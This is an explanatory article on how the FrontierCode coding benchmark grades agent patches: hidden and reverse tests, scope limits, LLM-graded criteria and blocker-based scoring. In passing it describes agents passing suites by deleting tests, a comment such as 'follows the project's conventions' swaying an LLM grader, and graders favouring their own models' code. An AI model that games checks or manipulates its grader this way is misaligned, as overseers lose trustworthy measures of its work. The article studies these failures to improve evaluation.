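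Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE are more open than FrontierCode. Terminal-Bench's tasks, reference solutions and tests are all public. Datacurve has put DeepSWE on GitHub and lets anyone browse the runs behind its scores. Anyone can therefore look up a DeepSWE task that a model failed and judge whether the prompt was clear enough, but only people Cognition has given access can do this for FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis has access and runs the 132 tasks itself, so not every FrontierCode score comes from Cognition.

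Secrecy keeps only the prompts, the criteria and the corrected reference solutions out of training data. The repositories are public, and so are the PRs that many of the tasks came from. A model may have been trained on those PRs, and an agent with internet access can look for them. DeepSWE avoids this problem because its solutions were never part of any project's public history.

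## Checks that run code or measure the patch

FrontierCode has four kinds of check that require little judgment. Three run code, and the fourth counts files and lines. Lu and colleagues prefer tests for anything a program can check, and use a language model to judge matters such as readability.

Suppose three agents receive the request "Initials should work however a name is spaced". Two of them make the same one-line fix and differ only in the test they add. One submits this patch:

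```diff
 # names.py
-    pieces = name.split(" ")
+    pieces = name.split()

 # test_names.py
+def test_extra_space():
+    assert initials("Ada  Lovelace") == "AL"
```

The other one tests "Grace Hopper", with a single space. The third agent fixes the bug by refactoring (reorganizing existing code). It moves the splitting step into a new function, `split_name`, in a new file, and rewrites five other files to use it. Its only test checks that `split_name("Grace Hopper")` returns the two words. The code works, but nobody asked for the reorganization.

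| Check | Passes when | Small fix, two-space test | Small fix, "Grace Hopper" test | Refactor, `split_name` test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical test | The benchmark's hidden tests pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Command | A shell command reports success | pass | pass | pass |
| Reverse-classical test | The agent's own tests fail on the base commit | pass | fail | pass, for the wrong reason |
| Scope check | The patch stays within limits on files and size | pass | pass | fail |

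### Classical tests

A classical test works much as in SWE-bench. The agent works in a container (an isolated software environment) and, as Epoch AI notes, does not see the tests. When the agent finishes, the grader copies the test files into the repository, runs them, and removes them so that they don't interfere with later checks, such as a count of the files in the patch. The criterion passes only if every test passes.

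For the address book, the hidden tests might cover names with two spaces, with three spaces, and with a space at the start. All three patches handle these correctly.

Classical tests can produce the same false positives and false negatives as SWE-bench's tests. For example, if the refactoring agent had also renamed `initials` to `get_initials`, the hidden tests would call a function that no longer exists. For complex tasks, FrontierCode first has a language model adjust the tests to the patch. Cognition calls this adaptive classical grading.

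Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reused the 2,294 tasks of SWE-bench but dropped 311 because the real fix did not reliably pass its own tests. Some tests depended on web requests that sometimes failed, some had a faulty setup, and others ran out of time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

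### Commands

A command check runs a command in the shell, the text interface to a computer's operating system. It passes if the command returns an exit code of 0, the number that programs conventionally return when they finish without errors. FrontierCode uses these checks to test mechanical cleanliness, by building the project and running its lint and style tools, and regression safety, presumably by running the project's existing tests.

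Such a command can cover the whole test suite, whereas SWE-bench runs only part of it.

Many formatting tools rewrite untidy code and then return an exit code of 0 because the rewriting succeeded. The jsonschema project's `make` command works this way, so a check that ran only `make` could pass a badly formatted patch. Under that task's guidelines, the agent must run `make` and ensure that no changes remain. To check this, the grader could commit the agent's patch, run `make`, and then run `git diff --exit-code`, which returns 1 if the formatter has changed anything.

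An agent can also make the test suite pass by weakening the tests. If a patch makes "Plato" give PP and deletes the test for "Plato", the suite still passes. A rule against editing existing test files would prevent this, but agents often need to add their own tests to those files.

The grader could instead restore the original tests before running them, but a correct change sometimes makes an old test out of date. Mündler and colleagues found that the real fixes in SWE-bench broke an average of 1.5 previously passing tests, and 607 in the most extreme case. A grader that required all the old tests to pass would reject some of those fixes. Lu and colleagues do not say which version of the existing tests FrontierCode runs.

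### Reverse-classical tests

Unlike SWE-bench, FrontierCode also grades the tests an agent writes. It runs them on code that still has the bug:

1. The grader takes the tests from the agent's patch and leaves out the fix.
2. It runs them on the base commit.
3. The check passes if the tests fail.

The two-space test crashes on the base commit, so the agent that wrote it passes the check. The "Grace Hopper" test produces GH on both the old and new code, so the agent that wrote it fails. That test would still pass if someone later reintroduced the bug.

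Agents often rely on checks that also pass on the original, unfixed code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempt 110 repair tasks several times each. They recorded the checks the agent ran and repeated them on the original code. Of the 2,548 checks that had passed on the agent's version and allowed a comparison, 46% also passed on the original code, so they could not show that the bug was gone. The checks included temporary scripts as well as tests, so the figure may be different for tests that agents submit.

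In one part of the experiment, Xu and Wu told the agent after each passing check whether the original code also passed it. In 13.6% of these runs, the agent ended with passing checks but none that could detect the bug, compared with 21.4% of runs where it got only a general reminder to consider what its check covered. Although its checks improved, the agent fixed about the same share of bugs either way (66.8% and 66.0%).

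Mündler and colleagues tested a much older model, GPT-4, and found a similar separation between writing tests and fixing issues. On 276 issues, the SWE-agent harness produced a successful test for 44 and a successful fix for 50. It produced both for only seven, about as many as expected by chance. Grading only the fix therefore gives little information about whether an agent can write a good test.

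The reverse-classical check, which Lu and colleagues list among their novel methods, uses an older idea. In test-driven development, programmers write a failing test before they write the code that makes it pass. SWE-bench's FAIL_TO_PASS tests follow the same principle, and SWT-Bench applied it to tests written by agents. In SWT-Bench, agents receive an issue and write only tests. At least one test must fail on the original code and pass after the real fix, and none may fail after the fix.

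### Why failing on the old code is not enough

FrontierCode's check uses only half of SWT-Bench's rule. It requires a test for a bug to fail on the base commit, because a test that passes there can't distinguish broken code from fixed code. But a test can also fail there for reasons unrelated to the bug.

The refactoring agent's test calls `split_name`, which does not exist on the base commit. Python raises an error there before comparing any result, so the test would fail whatever it asserted. The test includes no names with extra spaces, so it would still pass if `split_name` split names at each individual space, as the old code did.

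A Python test file usually imports the functions it needs at the top, so one missing function can stop every test in the file from running. The useless "Grace Hopper" test would then count as failing on the base commit too, only because it shares a file with the `split_name` test.

The table shows the result of running each test on three versions of the code. The last row adds a test with a wrong expected answer.

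| Agent's test | Base commit | Agent's own patch | Real fix | Can it detect the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spaces give "AL" | fail | pass | pass | yes |
| "Grace Hopper" gives "GH" | pass | pass | pass | no |
| `split_name` returns two words | fail (no such function) | pass | fail (no such function) | no |
| Two spaces give "A L" | fail | fail | fail | no |

Running the tests only on the base commit doesn't distinguish the good test from the `split_name` test or the one with the wrong answer. Running them on the agent's own patch exposes the wrong answer. A command that runs the full test suite would do this if the suite includes the agent's tests. Running the tests on the real fix, as SWT-Bench does, exposes both the wrong answer and the `split_name` test.

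In SWT-Bench, the best agent wrote a test that failed on the original code for 46.4% of issues, but it wrote one that also passed after the real fix for only 19.2%. That agent used GPT-4, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. In the 2026 experiment, 26.9% of the checks that failed on the original code and passed on the agent's patch failed on the developers' fix.

But some of those tests may have been good. Even a test of `split_name` that covered every kind of spacing would fail on the real fix, because the real fix has no function by that name. SWT-Bench largely avoids this problem because its agents do not write their own fix. FrontierCode's agents write both the fix and the tests, so running their tests on the reference solution would penalize some of them for a different but reasonable design.

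Lu and colleagues describe no guard against tests that fail on the base commit only because something is missing there. Xu and Wu guard against this by flagging any test that depends on a function from the agent's patch. If the test can't run on the original code because that function is missing, they leave the result out of the comparison.

That guard works better for bug fixes than for feature requests. The jsonschema task requires a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. A C++ test that calls it will not compile on the base commit, so excluding such tests would remove the most direct ones. The task's author could add an empty version of `LOG_WARNING` to the base commit, since the prompt already gives its name. A test would then fail there only if it checked what the function does.

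Lu and colleagues also do not say whether all of an agent's tests must fail on the base commit or only one. In SWE-bench, about a third of the tests that the real PRs add already pass on the old code, and such tests can be useful. For example, a test that "Plato" gives P passes before the fix but catches the faulty repair that returns PP. If every test must fail, an agent loses credit for adding that one. If only one must fail, an agent can pass this check with one good test and any number of useless ones.

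It is also unclear what happens when an agent submits no tests. The testing framework pytest returns a nonzero exit code when it finds no tests, so a carelessly written check could count missing tests as failing tests.

### When the old code is only slow

Performance fixes are harder to check because the old code usually gives the right answer but too slowly, so ordinary tests of its results pass on the base commit. This matters more since version 2.0, which added performance optimization tasks to the benchmark.

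Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, collected 1,262 performance fixes that AI agents had proposed to public projects. They re-ran 30 merged fixes that included test changes. In 28 cases, the tests could run on the old code. They passed in 17 of those cases, so they would have failed a reverse-classical check. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. Most of the failures must therefore have had another cause, but a reverse-classical check would still have accepted those tests. The 30 fixes were not a random sample, because Qi and colleagues needed ones they could build and measure.

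A speed test is useful only if its time limit falls between the running times of the old and new code. For rsbuild, a tool for building websites, an agent wrote a test that allows 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old code needs about 0.04 milliseconds, so it passes, and a reverse-classical check would rightly reject the test.

An agent did better on the scheduling app cal.com, where its fix reportedly cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Its test fails if the calculation takes more than 2 seconds, which would catch a return to the old method. A maintainer suggested a limit of 1 second, which would also catch some smaller slowdowns. But run time varies with the computer and what else it is running, so a test with a tight limit may pass on one run and fail on the next.

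A pure refactor has no failing test because the program should behave the same before and after, so a reverse-classical check makes no sense for it. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of FrontierCode's tasks use a reverse-classical check.

### Limits on files and size

A scope check compares the patch with limits set for the task. File rules can name the files that an agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. Requiring deletion is useful when new code replaces an old module, since an agent may leave the original in place. Size rules can limit the number of changed lines, the net growth (lines added minus lines removed) and the number of files. FrontierCode can also use a language model to check which part of a file a patch changes.

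For the `initials` bug, the limits might be 20 changed lines, a net growth of 10 lines, and changes only to `names.py` and `test_names.py`. The small fix adds three lines and removes one, so it passes. If the refactor adds 64 lines and removes 41 across eight files, it breaks every limit.

A real patch can be large by one of the three size measures and small by another. Qi and colleagues describe an agent's fix that replaced many random-number generators with one shared generator. It changed 16 files but hardly lengthened the code, and the person who had run the agent merged it within eight minutes. In another case, an agent added a cache (a store of recent results) to GitButler, a program for managing code changes. That fix changed only five files outside the tests but added far more code than it removed. A maintainer rejected it within 90 minutes, pointing out that the project already had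 caching built in.

| Patch | Changed lines | Net growth | Files | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small `initials` fix | 4 | 2 | 2 | invented |
| `initials` refactor | 105 | 23 | 8 | invented |
| Shared random-number generator | 62 | 2 | 16 | merged |
| GitButler cache | 188 | 162 | 5 | rejected |

A limit of ten files would have blocked the mergeable fix and passed the rejected one, while a limit of 50 net added lines would have done the opposite.

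The wider data also suggest that net growth is a better signal of whether a fix will be merged than the number of files. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within the same agent and within the same repository. Acceptance fell as the number of files rose, from 62% for fixes with at most one file of production code to 51% for those with three or more. But among fixes that needed coordinated changes to several files, merged and rejected fixes both touched a median of four. These are all performance fixes, and whether they were merged depended heavily on how often the repository had merged agents' work before, so they offer only rough guidance for FrontierCode.

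### When a limit punishes a sound fix

Some problems need a large patch. Qi and colleagues judged that 46% of the performance fixes changed several files to make a single improvement. The jsonschema task also needs a large patch, because the agent has to replace every warning message in the codebase. If the scope check allowed changes to fewer files than contain warnings, an agent could pass it only by leaving some warnings unreplaced.

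Automatically generated files can also inflate the count. In a small calendar project, Devin edited one source file but committed four files, because it included the rebuilt script, a compressed copy of it and a file that links the two to the source. Only some projects want such files in a PR, so the limit has to fit the project. A size limit that counts lines of test code also discourages the thorough testing that FrontierCode calls for elsewhere.

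Maintainers' tolerance for large patches also varies by type of project. In content, library and server projects, they accepted fixes that spanned several files about as often as other fixes. In programming languages, big-data systems and build tools, they accepted 37% of multi-file fixes and 56% of the rest. This is a good reason to let maintainers set the limits for their own tasks, as FrontierCode's method allows, instead of using one limit for every task.

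The reference solution is an obvious starting point for a limit, but an agent may need more lines to handle a case that the reference solution doesn't cover. The risk of setting the limit too low may be greater in version 2.0, which puts more emphasis on thoroughness. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, so a limit suited to the older tasks would often be too low. Lu and colleagues do not say how authors choose the limits or how much room they leave above the reference solution.

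The agent may not know the limits. The jsonschema prompt includes none, so an agent has to judge how large a patch the maintainer would accept. Lu and colleagues list scope restrictions among the requirements that can block a merge. When a size limit is a blocking requirement, exceeding it by one line reduces the score to zero.

For the `initials` bug, a limit of 20 changed lines would rule out the refactor but still allow the agent to repair `sort_name`, the other function that splits names at every single space. But if `sort_name` is in `sorting.py`, an agent that repairs it still fails the scope check, because the check allows changes only to `names.py` and `test_names.py`.

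## Checks that rely on a language model

FrontierCode uses a language model for questions that a test or a line count cannot answer. The model adapts the reference tests to a patch before they run, checks which part of a file the patch changes, and judges the patch against written criteria.

### Fitting the tests to the patch

Suppose the address-book project gets a new request: "Let people look up contacts by their initials." The reference solution adds a function called `find_by_initials`, and a hidden test calls it:

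```python
def test_lookup():
    people = ["Ada Lovelace", "Alan Turing"]
    assert find_by_initials(people, "AL") == ["Ada Lovelace"]
```

An agent writes a working function but names it `search_initials` and reverses the order of its two inputs. Without any adjustment, the test stops with an error and the agent fails, even though the request didn't specify a name.

Adaptive classical grading is meant to prevent this. Lu and colleagues built a tool, mutagent, in which a language model edits either the test environment or the application code until the two fit together. In this case it could edit the last line of the test:

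```python
    assert search_initials("AL", people) == ["Ada Lovelace"]
```

Or it could leave the test alone and add a small function to the agent's code that passes the call along:

```python
def find_by_initials(people, text):
    return search_initials(text, people)
```

The grader then runs the tests as usual, and they determine the result. The model only makes the edits and does not judge the patch.

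### When the adaptation hides a fault

A second hidden test searches for lowercase "al" and expects to find Ada Lovelace, because every other search in the address book ignores case. The agent's function is case-sensitive, so it finds nobody. This is a real fault, but a model adapting the test to the patch could make the test pass anyway. It could change "al" to "AL" in the test, change the expected answer to an empty list, or leave the test alone and write the connecting function so that it converts the text to capitals before passing it to the agent's code.

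The model therefore has to separate differences that don't matter from differences that do, and some are hard to place:

| How the patch differs from the reference solution | Should the tests adapt? |
|---|---|
| A new function has another name or another order of inputs | Yes, because the request specified neither |
| An error message has different wording | Usually, unless other programs read the message |
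| A search with no match returns `None` instead of an empty list | Only if the project has no convention for this |
| The existing function `initials` has a new name | No, because other people's code may call `initials` |
| A search in small letters finds nobody | No, because the function gives a wrong answer |

The scikit-learn task with the `copy` setting shows the limits of adapting tests. Its test requires a warning in one exact wording. Mutagent could adapt the test to accept a warning phrased differently. It could not properly adapt the test for an agent that made `copy` work but gave no warning, because it would have to delete what the test checks, so the task needs a better test.

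Lu and colleagues describe the resulting tests as deterministic, meaning they give the same result every time. That is true once the edits are made, but a language model may edit the same test differently on another run. Two agents that attempt the same task may also face slightly different tests. A simple program could catch some bad edits by checking that the test's inputs and expected answers have not changed. It would catch the switch from "al" to "AL" but not the connecting function that capitalizes the text. Lu and colleagues mention no such check and do not report how often mutagent makes a wrong edit.

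Other benchmarks avoid the problem by telling the agent more. SWE-Bench Pro gives agents the names that its tests use. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, specifies the interface that the new code must offer in 64% of its refactoring tasks. The tests then need no editing, but the agent no longer has to design the interface. FrontierCode does the same in its jsonschema task, where the prompt gives the new function's name and return type.

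### Checking where in a file the change falls

Suppose an agent repairs `initials` and also rewrites `full_name`, a function that already worked. Both functions are in `names.py`, and the patch is eight lines long, so it stays within FrontierCode's limits on files and size. A semantic scope check can still catch the unneeded rewrite by asking a language model whether all the changes in `names.py` fall inside `initials`.

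A program could answer that question by working out which function each changed line belongs to. But FrontierCode covers many programming languages, and each would need its own version of the program. Semantic checks can also test the nature of a change, such as whether a patch alters only the wording of messages and leaves the logic alone, and that is much harder to program.

Even the question about location can need judgment. An agent might put the splitting step in a small helper function directly above `initials`. The helper is technically outside `initials`, but many maintainers would not mind.

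People and language models often disagree about whether changes in a patch are necessary. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three Google engineers and a language model assess 115 patches. The engineers initially disagreed on 34 patches, nine of them because of changes that went beyond the bug. The model disagreed with the engineers' final verdict on 25 patches, nine of them also because of unnecessary changes. While preparing the grading instructions, the engineers had removed requirements that seemed superfluous, such as "changes must be minimal". Shi and colleagues suggest a general rule that unnecessary changes make a patch invalid.

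When FrontierCode's check names a specific function, it should be easier to apply than such a rule, because "Is every change inside `initials`?" leaves less room for opinion than "Is every change necessary?"

### Written criteria

A maintainer writes an instruction in ordinary language for matters such as readability, idiomatic code and the project's preferred architecture. A large language model, the LLM grader, reads the instruction and the agent's diff and gives a score. The patch passes the criterion if the score meets a threshold.

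One criterion for the `initials` bug might be, "The fix uses Python's own tools for splitting text." If the grader scores patches from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 7, a patch that uses `split()` might get a 10 and pass, while one with a thirty-line loop might get a 2 and fail. The threshold matters most for patches in between. If the grader scores the same patch twice and gives it a 6 and then an 8, the patch fails the criterion the first time and passes the second.

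One of FrontierCode's outside contributors estimated shortly after the launch that the benchmark has about 3,000 criteria and that a model judges roughly 60% of them. That would be about 1,800 criteria, or 12 per task. The estimate does not include how many of these are blockers, which matters because one wrong verdict on a blocker reduces a good patch's score to zero.

SWE Atlas illustrates how much written criteria can add to tests. Judged by tests alone, every model that Raghavendra and colleagues compared would pass 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The models met all the essential written criteria 15 to 40 percentage points less often. Many patches kept the program working but left behind old definitions or unused imports, or removed only some of the duplication they were meant to eliminate.

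A grader that reads only the diff can miss what the agent failed to change. By default, a Git diff shows the changed lines and three unchanged lines on either side. If a request covers ten places in the code and the agent changes nine, the tenth may not appear. The criterion's author can avoid this problem by listing all ten places in the criterion or by using a test. Letting the grader open the rest of the repository would also help, but Lu and colleagues mention only the diff.

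### The `LOG_WARNING` patch

The jsonschema task shows that FrontierCode can detect problems that ordinary tests would miss. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the program. The function must always print to standard error, a channel separate from the program's normal output. It must also add the `warning:` prefix itself and ignore the `--verbose` option, which controls how much detail the program prints.

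Some warnings run over several lines. A blocker requires the whole message to go through the new function, as in this shortened version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "You are opting in...\n"
              << "The only legit use case...\n"
              << "non-compliant...\n";
```

In C++, `<<` sends a piece of text to an output channel. `LOG_WARNING()` prints the prefix and hands back the channel, so the three lines follow one another in a single message. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

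```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "You are opting in...\n";
std::cerr << "The only legit use case...\n";
std::cerr << "non-compliant...\n";
```

Only the first line goes through the new function. The others go straight to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error, which the function happens to use. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` for each line would not have solved the problem, because `warning:` would then appear three times.

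Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test that runs the program and compares its output gives the same result for both. FrontierCode gives Opus's patch a zero, but a grader with only such tests would accept it if the rest of it was sound.

With some extra work, a test could detect the difference. The grader could replace `LOG_WARNING()` with a version that writes to a file and check whether the whole message ends up there. With Opus's patch, the file would contain only the first line. This would work for every agent because the prompt fixes the function's name and return type. Lu and colleagues do not specify what kind of check enforces the blocker, but they generally prefer an LLM grader for idiomatic code.

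### Would a maintainer refuse it?

There is a good case for asking the agent to change the patch. The request was to use the function for every warning, and the second and third lines are part of the warning. If the project later added an option to silence warnings, the maintainer would expect to change only `LOG_WARNING()`, since one purpose of a shared function is to allow such a change in one place. Users would then still see "The only legit use case..." without the line that explains what it refers to.

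Google's engineers set similar requirements. One of their example grading instructions requires a particular C++ syntax for setting a variable's initial value, even though others would also work. In a larger run, Shi and colleagues' model rejected 219 of the 504 patches that passed the tests. Of those rejections, 60.6% were for breaking a specified requirement, often one about style, design or idiom, although the patch might have fixed the bug.

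On the other hand, Opus's version works today, and fixing the lines would take a minute or two. A maintainer who otherwise liked the PR would probably leave a comment and merge the corrected version, or fix the lines themselves before merging. METR's maintainers likewise asked for changes to some human-written PRs that the projects had merged.

The criterion seems fair, since a careful reader could infer it from the request, but it is less clear that the criterion should be a blocker. A maintainer might refuse to merge this exact patch but would hardly consider it worthless. A zero gives it the same score as a patch that prints no warnings at all. Because Opus consistently makes the same choice, it probably fails the task on most or all of its five attempts.

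### How often LLM graders agree with people

Studies of LLM graders usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of the criteria. If each chose which ones to pass at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

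Two studies used this measure on tasks close to FrontierCode's. Shi and colleagues compared their model's verdicts on whole patches with the verdicts the three engineers reached after discussion. Raghavendra and colleagues had people and three models grade 200 individual yes-or-no criteria. Two other benchmarks also compared people's judgments with a model's. *ProjDevBench* (2026) has agents build complete projects, and several people and a model judged whether the submissions violated explicit requirements. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tests how well models review code. For 1,000 pairs of reviews, each pair covering the same PR, three experts and a model chose the better review.

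| Study | What the model judged | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| *SWR-Bench* | Which of two code reviews is better | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Shi and colleagues | Whether a patch is a valid fix | 0.57 |
| *ProjDevBench* | Whether code violates a stated requirement | 0.71 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Whether a response meets one narrow criterion | 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the model |

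Agreement is higher when the question is narrower. The studies used different models and material, which may also contribute, but the pattern makes sense. It favors FrontierCode's approach of splitting mergeability into about 20 criteria per task over asking a model whether it would merge the patch. Scale AI's agreement of 0.78 to 0.88 may be hard to match, though, because its experts had already removed criteria that at least two of three reviewers considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Its grading prompt also instructs the model to decide only whether the described feature is present, not whether it is desirable, and a criterion such as "The code is readable" cannot be judged that way.

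People don't agree perfectly either. In *SWR-Bench*, the experts agreed with one another about as much as the model agreed with them, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.63. In a preliminary study at Google, three engineers assessed 52 patches, each using instructions they had written alone, and their agreement was only 0.31 on a related measure for more than two raters. Three new engineers who shared carefully prepared instructions reached 0.66.

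Good instructions helped the model too. In the main Google study, a model drafted the instructions for each bug and engineers corrected them. The model's kappa with the engineers was 0.57 with the corrected instructions, 0.38 with the uncorrected drafts, and 0.39 with only the real fix for comparison. The drafts often required details of the real fix that a different but valid patch would lack. This supports Cognition's decision to have maintainers write the criteria, which costs far more than having a model generate them.

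Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that Shi and colleagues used, mostly erred by accepting invalid patches. It accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches and 22 of the 71 invalid ones. The engineers had at first disagreed on 14 of those 22. If FrontierCode's grader is lenient in the same way, it will pass more weak code than a maintainer would. However, current models are considerably stronger.

Most of this research concerns yes-or-no verdicts, whereas FrontierCode's grader gives a score that must reach a threshold. For *ProjDevBench*, a model also scored qualities such as readability, and its scores correlated strongly with people's. But even with a strong correlation, a model and a maintainer can disagree about which patches reach a threshold. If the model ranked every patch as the maintainer would but scored each one two points higher, it could pass many that the maintainer would fail.

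### Does the same patch get the same verdict twice?

Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times. The five verdicts were identical for all but about four of the 510 criteria (99.2%). The answers were agents' responses to questions about a codebase, so the result may not hold for diffs. It also comes from yes-or-no grading, which has no borderline scores that could shift across a threshold.

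Grades from different models agree less closely than repeated grades from the same model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded the same 1,306 items, the kappa between each pair ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. Switching to another grading model could therefore change some FrontierCode scores.

Cognition averages five attempts per task, which reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it. If a patch should pass every blocker, a random grading error can only lower its score. For example, if a task had three LLM-graded blockers and the grader judged each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless patch would pass all three about 86% of the time.

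### What can sway a grader

A model may grade its own work too generously. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 177 programming problems that had 5,685 hidden tests in total. They turned each test into a yes-or-no criterion and asked 12 models to judge, without running the code, whether it met the criterion. The models judged their own code and one another's, and the researchers compared these judgments with the actual test results.

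GPT-5 was correct 97% of the time, but when code failed a test, it was about 20 times as likely to miss the failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was correct 95% of the time, the ratio was 1.78. A ratio of 20 is possible even when mistakes are rare. If GPT-5 missed 0.5% of the failures in other models' code, it would miss 10% of those in its own. Favoritism may not explain the whole gap, since a model that misunderstands a problem while writing the code may misunderstand it again while grading.

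FrontierCode can run tests for questions like these, so its LLM-graded criteria are more like the subjective ones that Pombal and colleagues took from HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear preference for its own answers. The bias still shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. On another set of tasks, a majority vote of five models from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

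*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, warns that models used as judges have a length bias, which matters for readability scores. It also notes that AI-written code tends to be longer than necessary. A grader that prefers longer answers could therefore reward the verbosity that maintainers complain about. FrontierCode's size limits may counteract this in tasks that use them. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) lists position effects as another known problem, meaning that a verdict depends on the order in which a model sees two answers. This should not affect FrontierCode if its grader looks at one diff at a time.

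Superficial features of the code can also affect a model's judgment. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) changed the appearance of code in five programming languages without changing what it did. All the models tested were easily swayed, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 26.7 percentage points. In one example, a model correctly rejected a faulty program but accepted it after a sign of authority was added. Larger models were not always more resistant. GPT-4o is an old model, but FrontierCode could have a similar problem because the diff its grader reads includes the agent's own comments. A comment such as "follows the project's conventions" might help a patch that does not follow them.

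### What Cognition has not published

Lu and colleagues do not name the grading model, give the thresholds or report how often the grader agrees with the maintainers. Cognition's post on version 2.0 refers readers to the launch post for its grading methods. Epoch AI's description of version 1.1 does not name the grading model either.

Cognition doesn't name the grading model, which makes it hard to allow for self-preference. A Claude grader may have slightly inflated Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5, while a GPT grader may have understated it. By contrast, Raghavendra and colleagues disclose that their grader is Claude Opus 4.5 and publish its prompts, so readers know to be a little cautious about the scores of other Claude models.

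The thresholds determine how strict the benchmark is. Without knowing them, outsiders cannot tell whether a patch that fails on readability was hard to follow or just short of excellent. They also cannot tell whether Cognition has changed the thresholds or the grading model between versions.

The grader's agreement with maintainers matters most, because the grader is supposed to apply their standards. The maintainers test their criteria on sample solutions before a task is finished, but Lu and colleagues do not report how often the grader's verdicts on those solutions matched the maintainers'. Measuring this would take little work compared with the 40 hours spent on each task. Raghavendra and colleagues chose their grader using 200 human gradings, about one for every nine of FrontierCode's LLM-graded criteria.

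## How the criteria combine into a score

A FrontierCode task has about 20 criteria on average, and the grader combines a patch's results on them into a single score. A few of the rules for doing this matter much more than the rest.

### Blockers and non-blockers

The maintainer who writes a task gives each criterion a relative weight and marks it as a blocker or a non-blocker. Failing a blocker would stop a merge. Lu and colleagues count correctness checks as blockers, along with concerns such as performance and scope. Non-blockers are concerns a reviewer might comment on without refusing the PR, such as readability or type safety (whether the code handles each kind of data consistently).

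In the `initials` task, a crash on two spaces is clearly a blocker, and a vaguely named test is clearly not. A hand-written loop that reimplements `split()` could be either, depending on how much the maintainer minds it. Blockers can concern idiom as well as whether the code works, as with the multi-line warnings in the `LOG_WARNING` task.

### The scoring rule

Let *w* be a criterion's weight, and let *x* be 1 if the patch meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score *S* of one attempt is then:

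```
S = 0                           if x = 0 for any blocker
S = sum of (w × x) / sum of w   otherwise
```

An attempt passes if it meets every blocker, even if it fails non-blockers. The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass, and the reported score is the average of *S*.

Cognition has not published the weights or exactly how it normalizes the score. Lu and colleagues call the score a "weighted aggregate" of the items that a passing solution satisfies. Dividing by the total weight, as here, is the natural reading because they also have task authors write sample solutions that score anywhere from 0 to 100%.

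Cognition's wording suggests that blockers carry weight in the score too. If so, every passing patch has a minimum score. For example, if blockers hold 70% of a task's weight, a passing patch scores at least 70%, however untidy it is.

### Five attempts at one task

Suppose the `initials` task has seven criteria with a total weight of 10, and an agent attempts it five times. The weights and results here are invented.

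| Criterion | Weight | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker: hidden spacing tests pass | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blocker: the project's existing tests pass | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blocker: the agent's own test fails on the base commit | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Blocker: only `names.py` and `test_names.py` change | 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
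| Non-blocker: the fix uses Python's own splitting tools | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Non-blocker: the test's name describes what it tests | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-blocker: no leftover code | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Weighted share of criteria met | | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Score | | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Three of the five attempts pass, so the pass rate is 60%. The score is (100 + 90 + 0 + 0 + 80) / 5, or 54%. Without the zero rule, the score would be 90%.

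Attempts 2, 3 and 4 each miss one criterion with a weight of 1. Attempt 2 uses a loop where `split()` would do and loses 10 points. Attempt 3 also fixes `sort_name` in another file, and attempt 4 tests only "Grace Hopper". Both score 0 because the criteria they miss are blockers. Attempt 5 is the untidiest of the five but still scores 80%. Whether a criterion is a blocker therefore usually affects the score much more than its weight does.

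The rule is this harsh because a maintainer cannot merge 90% of a patch, and because without it an agent could earn points for neat formatting on code that does not work. But a patch that needs only a minute's correction can also score zero, as with the `LOG_WARNING` patch.

### How blockers compound

An agent has to meet all of a task's blockers in the same attempt, so even a small chance of failing each one adds up. If an agent met each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰) on a task with ten blockers, and in about 49% on a task with fourteen.

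| Chance of meeting each blocker | All of 10 blockers | All of 14 blockers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 23% |
| 95% | 60% | 49% |
| 97% | 74% | 65% |
| 99% | 90% | 87% |

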